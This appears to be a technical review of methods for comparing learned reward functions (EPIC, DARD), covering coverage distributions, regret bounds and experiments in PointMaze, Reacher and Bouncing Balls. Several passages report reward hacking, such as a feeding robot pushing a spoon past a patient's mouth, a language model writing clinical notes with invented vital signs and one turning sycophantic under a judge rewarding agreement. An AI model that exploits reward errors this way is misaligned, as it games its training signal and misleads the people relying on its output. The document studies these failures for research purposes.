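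The mixture reveals the fault because it combines the two policies' behavior. The mirage is far from the agent's starting point and on the other side of the wall, so random movement rarely gets there. The expert goes around the wall but then heads straight for the goal without passing the mirage. Under the mixture, a run of expert actions often takes the agent around the wall, and random actions then make it wander off the direct path.

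This success depended on where the mirage was. A similar fault in a corner that neither policy approaches would presumably go undetected with the mixture too. The mixture also required an expert policy. Gleave and colleagues trained one on the true reward, which is possible in a benchmark but usually not elsewhere.

Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test, including the rollout method, can only predict behaviour on the transitions it visits. For Mirage, though, the rollout method would have worked better than EPIC with either of the two simpler distributions. Training a policy on Mirage is effectively a search for high reward, and the poor returns suggest that it found Mirage's misleading reward.

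### Distributions chosen to be bad

Gleave and colleagues also tried four coverage distributions that they expected to work badly:

- Shuffled draws states, actions and next states independently, at the frequencies with which the random policy produces them.
- Ind draws every component of the state and next state independently from a normal distribution, and actions from a uniform one. Most of the resulting transitions are physically impossible.
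- Jail confines the random policy to a square 0.09 units wide, with the goal 0.5 units away.
- Wrong corner uses a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

The table gives the EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Shuffled | Ind | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state-only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
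| AIRL, state-action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In Jail, the regression model is farther from the true reward than the state-action AIRL reward is, although the model produced some of the best policies and the AIRL reward produced the worst. The model's distance of 705 means it is almost uncorrelated with the true reward inside the square, probably because the true reward barely changes over such a small area, so even small errors in the model dominate the correlation.

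Ind has the opposite weakness. It keeps the four learned rewards in the right order, but their distances all fall between 398 and 628. The regression model is 11 times as far from the true reward under Ind as under the random policy, because Ind tests it mostly on jumps across the maze that its training did not require it to fit. Ind also fails to detect Mirage, probably because it spreads its probability over so many transitions that very little falls near the mirage state.

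Gleave and colleagues write that EPIC's ranking changed under only one of these distributions, but their table shows changes under two, since the AIRL rewards also swap places under the wrong-corner policy. NPEC's ranking also changed under two, so EPIC's was no more stable than NPEC's in this test. ERC's ranking changed under both distributions on which it could be computed.

The researchers advise broad coverage of plausible transitions. A distribution that is too narrow misses faults outside it and may contain too little variation to compare rewards reliably, while one that is too broad puts most of its weight on transitions that never happen. The mixture avoided both problems in PointMaze, but choosing a good distribution was easier there because the researchers knew the maze, the goal and the fault they had planted.

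### Rewards that suit only the policy trained beside them

Mirage was built deliberately, but ordinary reward learning can produce similar faults. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found them in rewards learned from preferences. They trained the reward alongside a policy, called the sampler, which generated the trajectories for comparison. They then froze the finished reward and trained a new policy, called a relearner, on it from scratch.

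One test used a 20-by-20 grid with a wall dividing it into an inside half and an outside half. The true reward favours staying inside. Samplers usually did so, so there was little data from the outside half, and the reward network sometimes gave spuriously high values there. Some relearners did better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five reward networks reduced the spurious values, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

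The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. McKinney and colleagues trained the sampler for between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the sampler improved but the relearner got worse. At 8 million steps, the comparisons came mostly from trajectories with high reward. They suspect that the reward model learns little from such data about the poor behaviour that every new policy starts with. If so, the data lack coverage of what a policy does early in training, rather than of some distant part of the environment.

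A related failure had already appeared in PointMaze, where the AIRL generators performed about as well as the expert, but new policies trained on the finished AIRL rewards failed even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggested that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generators visited and wrong elsewhere. Their result for the state-action reward fits poorly with this explanation. A generator that performs like the expert should visit similar transitions, so the reward's EPIC distance under the expert's distribution should be small, but it was 930. This evidence is not conclusive, because EPIC's canonicalisation also uses rewards for transitions outside the data.

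Another possible explanation is that the generator never learned from the final reward alone. In adversarial training the reward keeps changing, and the policy takes only a few training steps on each version, so the last version may have lost signals that guided the policy earlier. To address this, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, kept the trajectories of all past policies for the discriminator to learn from, averaged several discriminators, and occasionally restarted the policy from scratch.

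The earlier results on AIRL disagree. Fu and colleagues reported that new policies trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the altered maze, while those trained on the state-action reward did not. Gleave and colleagues found that policies trained on either reward failed. The results may differ because Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation and policy-training algorithm.

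Later experiments by Sapora and colleagues support the more pessimistic result, although they used GAIL, a close relative of AIRL, on simulated walking robots. They trained new policies on the standard method's rewards in the same environments the demonstrations came from. These policies ended with negative returns for the four-legged Ant and levelled off below the expert's return for the other robots. New policies did much better with the remedies.

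Relearning can also succeed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward, citing the failures McKinney and colleagues reported as the reason for the test. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic tasks. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

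### Later tests of EPIC

A distance can change little between coverage distributions and still rank reward models in the wrong order. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) measured EPIC under random and expert coverage in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. On the same scale as above, a regression model's distance from the true reward was 182 under random coverage and 175 under expert coverage, and a preference model's was 165 and 170. EPIC placed the preference model slightly closer under both distributions, but policies trained on that model had an average return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression model. Wulfe et al. attribute this to EPIC's use of rewards for impossible transitions, a problem that changing D alone does not remove.

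McKinney and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction in a small grid world, where the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but relearners did not get noticeably worse.

Missing data can also make equivalent rewards look different. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, compared samples from pairs of rewards that differed only by shaping, so the correct distance was zero. When an agent in a grid world could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation. In the sampled version of EPIC they used, missing transitions distort the averages meant to cancel the shaping.

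Researchers still use EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that have a language model write a reward as code, train policies on it and then revise it. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing gains, probably because they mainly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence of this. But a small distance between two versions of a reward is not enough to show it, since a revision can also change the reward in places that D rarely covers.

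## Why rewards that agree on covered transitions can yield bad policies

In an environment with one state and three actions, two reward functions can be a small distance apart even though optimizing one gives the worst possible policy under the other. Mirage produced a similar result in PointMaze, but the cause is easier to isolate in the smaller environment because it has no sampling error or imperfect policy training.

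### Three actions

Suppose an agent is always in the same state and chooses among actions a, b and c. The discount rate is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. The true reward R is 1 for a and 0 for b and c. The learned reward R̂ matches R on a and c but is 2 for b. An agent that optimises R̂ takes b and gets a return of 0, the worst possible, when the best possible is 1.

Let the coverage distribution D assign probability δ to b and split the rest evenly between a and c. The two rewards differ by 2 on b and are equal elsewhere, so their mean absolute difference over D is 2δ, or 0.002 when δ = 0.001.

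The EPIC distance is also easy to compute. With one state and no discounting, canonicalisation only subtracts a constant from each reward, so the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between R and R̂ themselves. Writing p for (1 − δ)/2, the probability of action a, we have

Variance of R = p(1 − p)

Variance of R̂ = p + 4δ − (p + 2δ)²

Covariance = p(1 − p − 2δ)

At δ = 0.001 these come to 0.2500, 0.2520 and 0.2490. The correlation is 0.992 and the EPIC distance is 0.063.

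For small δ, the EPIC distance is about 2√δ. The standard deviation of R is about ½, so an error of 2 is four standard deviations. This error occurs with probability δ, so the root-mean-square difference is about 4√δ standard deviations, and the EPIC distance is half that number.

Under uniform coverage, δ is 1/3, the covariance is zero and the EPIC distance is 0.707. That is a clear warning, but the learned optimum is still b and the agent still loses everything. Changing D changed the distance by a factor of 11 but did not change the regret, because D is used only to calculate the distance and does not affect the agent's behavior.

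### EPIC's regret bound

This may seem to conflict with the main theoretical result of Gleave and colleagues, their Theorem 4.9, which bounds regret in terms of the EPIC distance. Let π\* be an optimal policy for R and π̂ an optimal policy for R̂, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Then

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) × (EPIC distance between R and R̂)

‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of R over D. K is a coverage coefficient, meaning that at every time step, the probability of each transition under either policy is at most K times its probability under D. If D gives probability zero to a transition that either policy makes, no such K exists and the theorem does not apply.

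The proof starts from e, the mean absolute difference between two rewards over D. At any time step, π\* makes each transition at most K times as often as D does, so the mean absolute difference over its own transitions is at most Ke. Adding up the steps with their discounts, the returns of π\* under the two rewards differ by at most Ke/(1 − γ). The same holds for π̂. Now split the regret into three parts, with a subscript for the reward that each return uses:

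J_R(π\*) − J_R(π̂) = [J_R(π\*) − J_R̂(π\*)] + [J_R̂(π\*) − J_R̂(π̂)] + [J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is optimal for R̂. Each outer bracket is at most Ke/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2Ke/(1 − γ).

Applying this result to the canonical rewards, each divided by its L2 norm, gives a bound in terms of the EPIC distance. The mean absolute difference between the rescaled rewards is at most their root-mean-square difference, which is twice the EPIC distance. The regret in these rescaled units is therefore at most 4K/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance. Undoing the rescaling multiplies this bound by the norm of R's canonical form. That form is a sum of four terms, each with norm at most ‖R‖₂, so its norm is at most 4‖R‖₂ and the regret in the original units is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance.

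The proof also requires D to draw the state, action and next state independently. With a single state, this holds as long as D_A matches the action frequencies in D, so the theorem covers the three-action example.

In that example, π̂ always takes b, which has probability 0.001 under D, so K is at least 1,000. The bound is 16 × 1,000 × 0.707 × 0.063, or about 713. Regret cannot exceed 1 here, so the bound is true but vacuous. The table repeats the calculation for other values of δ.

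| δ | Mean absolute difference | EPIC distance | Smallest K | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (uniform) | 0.667 | 0.707 | 3 | 19.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.508 | 10 | 54.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.194 | 100 | 219 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 1,000 | 713 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 10,000 | 2,262 | 1 |

As δ falls, K grows in proportion to 1/δ while the distance shrinks only in proportion to √δ, so the bound gets looser even as the distance gets smaller. Much of the excess comes from replacing the mean absolute difference with the root-mean-square difference. The intermediate bound, 2Ke/(1 − γ), equals 4 in every row. Even a tighter bound couldn't guarantee a regret below 1 in this example, because the actual regret is 1.

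Regret can be at most the range of R divided by (1 − γ), so the theorem's bound is informative only when it is below that value. If ‖R‖₂ is about as large as the range of R, this requires an EPIC distance below 1/(16K). The closest learned reward in PointMaze had a distance of 0.026 under the mixture distribution, so K would have to be below about 2.4. The finite theorem does not strictly apply to PointMaze, which is continuous, but the comparison gives a sense of scale.

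K is usually much larger than that. For the robot in the hall, uniform coverage of all 48 triples gives K = 48, the number of states squared times the number of actions. Restricting D to the 13 transitions the dynamics allow, weighted equally, lowers K to 13. This is the theoretical reason for leaving impossible transitions out of D. With a million states and ten actions, uniform coverage of every triple could require a K of 10¹³.

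### Why K covers two policies

The theorem requires D to cover both π̂ and π\*. Covering π̂ guards against overestimates, like the one for action b, while covering π\* guards against underestimates of good actions.

Exchanging the two rewards in the example makes b truly worth 2, while the learned reward gives it 0. The EPIC distance is still 0.063, because a pseudometric is symmetric. The agent now takes a and earns 1 when it could have earned 2, so it loses half of the achievable reward instead of all of it. It misses a better option that the data hardly covered, but still takes the best of the well-covered ones.

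Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed dataset, uses a quantity closely related to K. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the single-policy concentrability coefficient as the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, of the optimal policy's visit frequency to that of the data-collecting policy. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee better performance than the policy that collected the data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) gives a similar result for labelling. If the data omit a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, labels alone cannot recover it, whichever examples are labelled.

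An agent that simply maximises its learned reward can choose a bad policy even when the data cover the optimal one, as action b shows. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares this greedy agent with a pessimistic one, which discounts options with little data behind them. The pessimistic agent's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy. The greedy agent's guarantee depends on how well they cover every policy that some reward model in the candidate class could lead it to choose, because π̂ is unknown before training.

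*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound with the same structure for language models trained to maximise a learned reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The regret, measured on an objective that includes the penalty, is at most the product of half the optimisation strength, the variance of the reward error over the labelled data, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a model to its probability in the data, taken over the trained model, the model that training on the true reward would give, and every intermediate model between the two. This factor can be enormous, so the bound can be large even when the reward error on the data is small.

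### Which comes first, the coverage or the error

Theorem and example are compatible because they place "for every" and "there is" in a different order. Logicians call these phrases quantifiers, and exchanging them changes what a statement means. The two statements are:

- For every D that gives positive probability to all transitions, and every tolerance ε, there is a threshold such that any learned reward closer to R than the threshold has regret below ε.
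- For every threshold, there is a D that gives positive probability to all transitions, and a learned reward closer to R than the threshold, such that the agent loses all of the achievable reward.

To prove the statement that fixes D, let m be the smallest probability that D assigns to any transition. No transition has probability above 1 under any policy, so K = 1/m works for every policy. The regret is then at most 2e/(m(1 − γ)), which is below ε whenever e is below εm(1 − γ)/2. For the EPIC distance, Theorem 4.9 applies, and the threshold is εm(1 − γ)/(16‖R‖₂).

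The three-action example proves the statement with a fixed threshold. Suppose the mean absolute difference must be below e, and δ is less than both e/2 and 1/3. Then all three actions have positive probability, the difference is 2δ < e, and the agent still takes b. The EPIC distance also goes to zero as δ does, so the same construction works for any EPIC threshold.

The first proof gives a threshold proportional to m, so a D with a smaller m needs a lower threshold, and no single threshold works for every D. Gleave and colleagues write that the returns of the two optimal policies converge as the EPIC distance goes to zero. This is correct for a fixed D with adequate coverage, but it does not establish what a distance of, say, 0.05 implies under a D nobody has examined. In the last row of the table, the distance is 0.020, smaller than that of any learned reward in PointMaze under any of the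 three main distributions, yet the loss is total. A reported distance can therefore support a claim about regret only if it comes with a K, or at least a description of D. Even with D fixed, the bound scales with ‖R‖₂ instead of the range of achievable returns, so it does not make EPIC sound in the stricter sense that motivated STARC.

In continuous environments, a finite K may not exist. A deterministic policy can visit only states on a curve through the state space. A smooth D gives that curve probability zero, so a reward could take any values there without changing the distance. Gleave and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that rewards are Lipschitz, which limits how quickly a reward can change between nearby transitions. Two rewards that nearly agree at covered points then cannot differ much at points close by.

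The continuous bound has two terms, one proportional to the EPIC distance and the other to a relaxed Wasserstein distance between D and the transitions the policies make, discounted over time. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another, and the relaxed version lets each part of D count more than once. The theorem as written uses the Lipschitz constant of the original rewards, but its proof requires the constant of the standardised ones. With the original constant, halving both rewards would halve the regret but quarter the Wasserstein term.

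That term does not shrink when the EPIC distance does. Gleave and colleagues prove separately that regret still goes to zero as the distance does if D has a density above some positive minimum everywhere. A Lipschitz function that is large at one point is also large in a small ball around it. D gives every such ball some minimum probability, so a large difference anywhere would noticeably raise the average difference. The proof again fixes D before letting the distance shrink.

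### The argument, premise by premise

The three-action example shows that the failure is possible. Whether it happens with a given learned reward depends on four premises:

1. D rarely or never includes some transitions, so there is a gap in coverage.
2. The learned reward is wrong in the gap.
3. Policy training reaches the gap.
4. The learned reward there is high enough for the trained policy to prefer it.

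All four conditions hold by construction in the example, and removing any one of them removes the problem. With uniform coverage, the distance is large enough to reveal the fault. If the learned reward for b is 0, there is no error, and if b is unavailable, the agent cannot take it. The error must also be an overestimate. If the learned reward gives −2 for b instead of 2, the EPIC distance at δ = 0.001 is still 0.063, but the agent takes a and has no regret. Overestimates and underestimates affect a correlation in much the same way, but only the overestimate leads the agent to choose b.

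Gaps in coverage are almost unavoidable outside small environments because no practical dataset includes every transition. The way people collect data also tends to create gaps. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated the data by adding random actions to an expert policy. Nearly all the trajectories moved the spoon in front of the patient's face, and few if any went behind the head.

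Errors on transitions outside the coverage distribution are likely, but not certain, because fitting a reward to data limits its errors only where there are data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models that perform alike on their training distribution can give sharply different rewards once a policy moves off it. When they do, at least some of them must be wrong.

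Tien and colleagues measured this effect by using EPIC to compare the same learned and true rewards over two distributions. The distance was 0.210 over the data used for reward learning and 0.707, the value for uncorrelated rewards, over the states visited in policy training. A smaller network had distances of 0.233 and 0.598, so the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the learning data but farther from it on the policy's states. Label noise produced a similar reversal in the feeding task. A reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on clean labels over the learning data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it over the policy's states (0.164 against 0.130).

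Two of their results limit how far this explanation applies. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a reward trained on 780 comparisons gave a poor policy a higher score than the expert's, but one trained on 52,326 comparisons scored the expert's higher. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a quantity the network received as an input. A model that has learned the right rule can be accurate even outside its training data. In the other result, they hid information about the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The learned reward's distance from the true reward was already 0.684 on the training data, so comparing the two rewards on those data was enough to reveal the fault.

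Whether the agent reaches the gap depends on how hard it optimises. The three-action example shows this if the agent uses best-of-N sampling instead of choosing the best action outright. It draws N actions from D and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With δ = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| N | Chance of choosing b | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.99 |
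| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 0.00 |

Sampling helps when N is small, because the samples usually include a and rarely include b. The harm becomes severe when N approaches 1/δ, which equals K. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves more generally that, on some problems, the regret of best-of-N sampling is at least a constant times √N times the reward model's error. For a fixed error on the data, a larger N then does more harm.

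Real training runs can have the same rise and fall. In one experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a language model on scores from a medical grading rubric and tracked its performance on a different medical benchmark with a more trustworthy score. Both scores rose at first, so someone who stopped training early would have seen only improvement. The trustworthy score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

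The results of Tien and colleagues most directly test the premise that the learned reward contains an attractive error. They trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward, then scored both policies under both rewards.

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test comparisons | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | True score of the learned reward's policy | True score of the policy trained on the true reward |
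|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy trained on it higher than the good one, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in policy training. The feeding robot's reward had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two agree as long as the spoon is in front of the face. Behind the head, the signed distance keeps falling, so the learned reward keeps rising, and the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth. In Reacher, where a robot arm should touch a target, fast movement correlated slightly with reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

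### Is the gap contrived?

One could object that the three-action example is contrived, because its designer chose where the gap is and put a positive error inside it. No one chooses the errors in an ordinary learned reward, and an error with a random location and sign might do little harm.

This point is fair for a single rare action but much weaker when there are many, because optimisation selects whichever action has the highest learned reward. Suppose there are 500 rarely covered actions instead of one, all with a true reward of 0, and each has an independent 1% chance of a learned reward above 1. About 99% of these actions are harmless, but the chance that at least one has a learned reward above 1 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and the agent then prefers it to a. The errors of a neural network are not independent, so the true chance could be much lower or higher, but optimisation can select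 a bad action even if no adversary chose the errors.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version in which the error comes from ordinary statistical estimation. They fit a reward to pairwise comparisons by maximum likelihood. For one four-action problem, a policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are, while a pessimistic policy's regret falls in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Zhu and colleagues chose the problem and the sampling distribution, so part of the objection still applies. The order of quantifiers above also holds for their result. If every relevant comparison kept a fixed positive share of the data, the fitted reward would converge to the true one and the regret would go to zero, so some comparison must be missing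 or make up a shrinking share of the data as the dataset grows.

Harmful gaps can also arise without anyone planting them, as in the feeding robot's reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another case, in which a reward model for language had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. These cases are weak evidence of how often such gaps arise. Tien and colleagues selected their main tasks because the failure occurred in them, and it did not occur in HalfCheetah with enough data.

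Dandapanthula and colleagues tested whether labelling examples from the coverage gap leads to better policies. A small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, and a second model scored the notes for completeness. The scoring rubric rewarded recorded vital signs, so the second model overrated notes containing invented ones. Among the original model's notes, 1.6% had three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had another model revise the rubric using eight labelled notes, then trained the note-writer on the revised scores. When the eight notes came from the original model's ordinary output, that share rose to 19.8% and a reference score for quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When they came from a distribution weighted towards outputs that optimisation could make common, the share fell to 1.0% and the quality score was 0.658. A stronger language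 model, not physicians, assigned the reference scores.

A more controlled experiment measured how many extra samples ordinary sampling requires. A model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and a judge was deliberately designed to reward agreement with the user. Optimisation raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on every possible answer took about 450 samples from the reweighted distribution but more than 14,000 from the model's ordinary output. The ratio of about 31 is close to 1/0.031, which is how many times more often a policy that always gave the wrong answer would give it than the original model did.

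## DARD and SRRD: rewards queried outside the data

Poor coverage, which made Mirage look good by hiding its fault, can also make a good reward look bad, because EPIC's canonical form includes rewards for impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al.) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain nothing similar, so the network's output for that transition is arbitrary. Two rewards can therefore appear to disagree when they differ only on transitions that no policy can make.

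To isolate the second kind, Wulfe and colleagues built a reward called Feasibility. It equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it do at least as well as policies trained on the true reward, but in one environment its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.64, close to the 0.71 between unrelated rewards. They concede that one could justifiably call two such rewards different when the dynamics are unknown. If the dynamics are known and stable, however, the noise is irrelevant.

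### DARD's transformation

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), has the same two steps as EPIC but takes next states from a transition model T. T can be a simulator, a formula or a network trained to predict the dynamics τ. The transformed reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'') ]

A is an action drawn from D_A, S' is a next state drawn from T starting at s, and S'' is one drawn from T starting at s'. DARD is the Pearson distance over D between two transformed rewards. The table shows how shaping R with a potential Φ changes each term.

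| Term | Does the transition follow the dynamics? | What shaping adds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | yes, if it comes from real data | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S'') | yes | γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | yes | −γΦ(S') + Φ(s) |
| −γR(S', A, S'') | not in general | −γ²Φ(S'') + γΦ(S') |

The last column sums to zero, so shaping cancels. This holds for any T, even an inaccurate one, and doesn't require EPIC's condition that S and S' have the same distribution.

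The last term, which is the weak point, is the reward for jumping from a state the agent could reach from s to a state it could reach from s'. In a physical simulation with short time steps, those two states are close together, so the learned reward for the jump is probably still reasonable.

In a world of separate rooms, the jump is no more realistic than teleporting. In the example of the robot in the hall, EPIC with uniform D_S and D_A uses all 35 impossible transitions. If D contains only the 13 possible transitions, DARD still uses 18 of the impossible ones, all of them jumps from one room to another. DARD excludes the reward of one million for arriving in room C after action a, which distorted EPIC's canonical rewards. But when DARD transforms the move from the hall to room A, jumps into A from B or C make up two thirds of the last term's weight.

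### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers past randomly bouncing balls to reach a goal, and then the agent and the goal both move to new random positions. The other environment is Reacher, the simulated robot arm. The transition model for Bouncing Balls assumed that every ball keeps its velocity, and for Reacher they used the simulator itself as the model.

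The researchers compared the true reward with five others: a shaped version, Feasibility and three neural networks. The first network is a regression model fitted to the shaped reward on ordinary data. The second, "shuffled" regression, differs only in its training data, which pair states with random next states and so include the teleports that EPIC evaluates. The third is a preference model. They trained policies on every reward and repeated the whole procedure, including data collection, five times. The tables give distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, under random and expert coverage.

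**Bouncing Balls**

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 642 | 601 | 12.2 |
| Shuffled regression | 12.3 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 12.7 | 690 | 613 | 12.0 |
| Preferences | 110 | 60.0 | 697 | 650 | 10.8 |

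**Reacher**

| Reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 0 | 529 | 221 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 30.9 | 130 | 27.3 | 60.8 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 49.7 | 184 | 182 | 175 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 63.5 | 251 | 165 | 170 | 32.8 |

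The two regression models in Bouncing Balls show EPIC's problem most clearly. They differ only in whether their training data included teleports, and they produce equally good policies. Yet under random coverage, EPIC gives a distance of 14.4 for the model trained with teleports and 690 for the one trained without them. A plain Pearson distance with no canonicalisation gives 642 for both, so EPIC's canonicalisation made the result slightly worse for the model trained without teleports.

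The size of this effect is partly due to the experiment's design. Wulfe and colleagues gave the Bouncing Balls networks input features that they expected to cause problems, such as the squared distance each ball moves in one step, which becomes very large when a ball teleports. In Reacher, the networks received the plain state, action and next state, and the regression model's EPIC distance was lower, at 182.

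Reacher is the better test of ranking because the returns differ so much. EPIC misranks the regression and preference models there, but the gap between their EPIC distances is small compared with its uncertainty (the standard errors under random coverage are 3.9 and 10.8), so the result probably shows only that EPIC doesn't distinguish the two models. DARD ranks them correctly under both distributions, by several standard errors.

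DARD's values vary more with the coverage distribution than EPIC's do. In Reacher, the regression model's DARD distance rises from 49.7 under random coverage to 184 under expert coverage, while its EPIC distance barely changes. The good regression model's distance under expert coverage is almost three times the poor preference model's under random coverage, so DARD distances are comparable only when they are computed with the same coverage distribution D.

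The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes DARD as the more predictive and accurate of the two, but the evidence for this is thin. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC also ranks the regression model ahead of the preference model, so DARD's advantage in ranking models trained on ordinary data rests on one pair of models in Reacher. Wulfe and colleagues also ran a larger test on 128 Reacher rewards with random weights on distance, effort and reaching the goal, and smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. But those rewards were formulas with sensible values everywhere, so the test didn't involve the problem DARD was meant to solve.

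EPIC distance also failed to predict performance in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, where the correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the reference reward and its benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on another. Impossible transitions may have contributed, but narrow coverage is at least as good an explanation, because the distances were computed on transitions from a competent policy.

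### Noise and errors in the transition model

DARD did badly in PointMaze, where EPIC had done well. Wulfe and colleagues found that a regression model had DARD distances of 195 and 480 under random and expert coverage, compared with EPIC distances of 14.8 and 34.2. They attribute this to the maze's short time steps. DARD subtracts the rewards of nearby transitions from each reward. If the true reward hardly changes from one step to the next, the subtraction removes most of the signal and leaves the noise.

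As a simplified example, suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 across the maze but only 0.01 among transitions within a step or two of each other, and the learned reward adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The Pearson distance between the untransformed rewards is 0.017. If the transformation leaves only the local variation and the noise, the distance is 0.38. The same problem affected EPIC in Jail, where all the data came from a small square, but it can affect DARD even when D covers the whole maze.

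When Wulfe and colleagues made the time steps five times longer, the DARD distances fell to 16.3 and 47.5, much closer to EPIC's 6.3 and 25.4. They had also lengthened the time steps in Reacher and added a bonus for reaching the goal, so that nearby transitions would have different rewards. The Reacher results therefore come from a task adapted to suit DARD. PointMaze suits EPIC because its true reward doesn't depend on the next state. Networks fitted to that reward learn to ignore the next state, so teleports do little harm.

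The transition model is another source of error. With a trained network as T, the distances in both environments were nearly the same as before, except in Reacher under expert coverage, where the regression model's distance fell from 184 to 143. The expert keeps the arm's tip close to the goal, where a small error in the tip's predicted position can change whether the reward includes the bonus. The network tended to overestimate how far the tip would move, which put many predicted positions clearly outside the bonus zone. Rewards there are easier to learn, so the two reward functions looked more alike than they were.

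An inaccurate T can also make DARD completely miss a difference between two rewards. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions because they are rare in its data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then have a DARD distance of zero, unless D contains some collisions. Even an accurate T is useful only if the dynamics stay about the same in deployment.

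### Objections from theory

Skalse and colleagues question the transformation. Its last term depends jointly on s and s', which no potential-shaping term can do, so the transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original. They write that it is unclear whether the two rewards rank policies the same way. They also point out that applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once, and that Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound.

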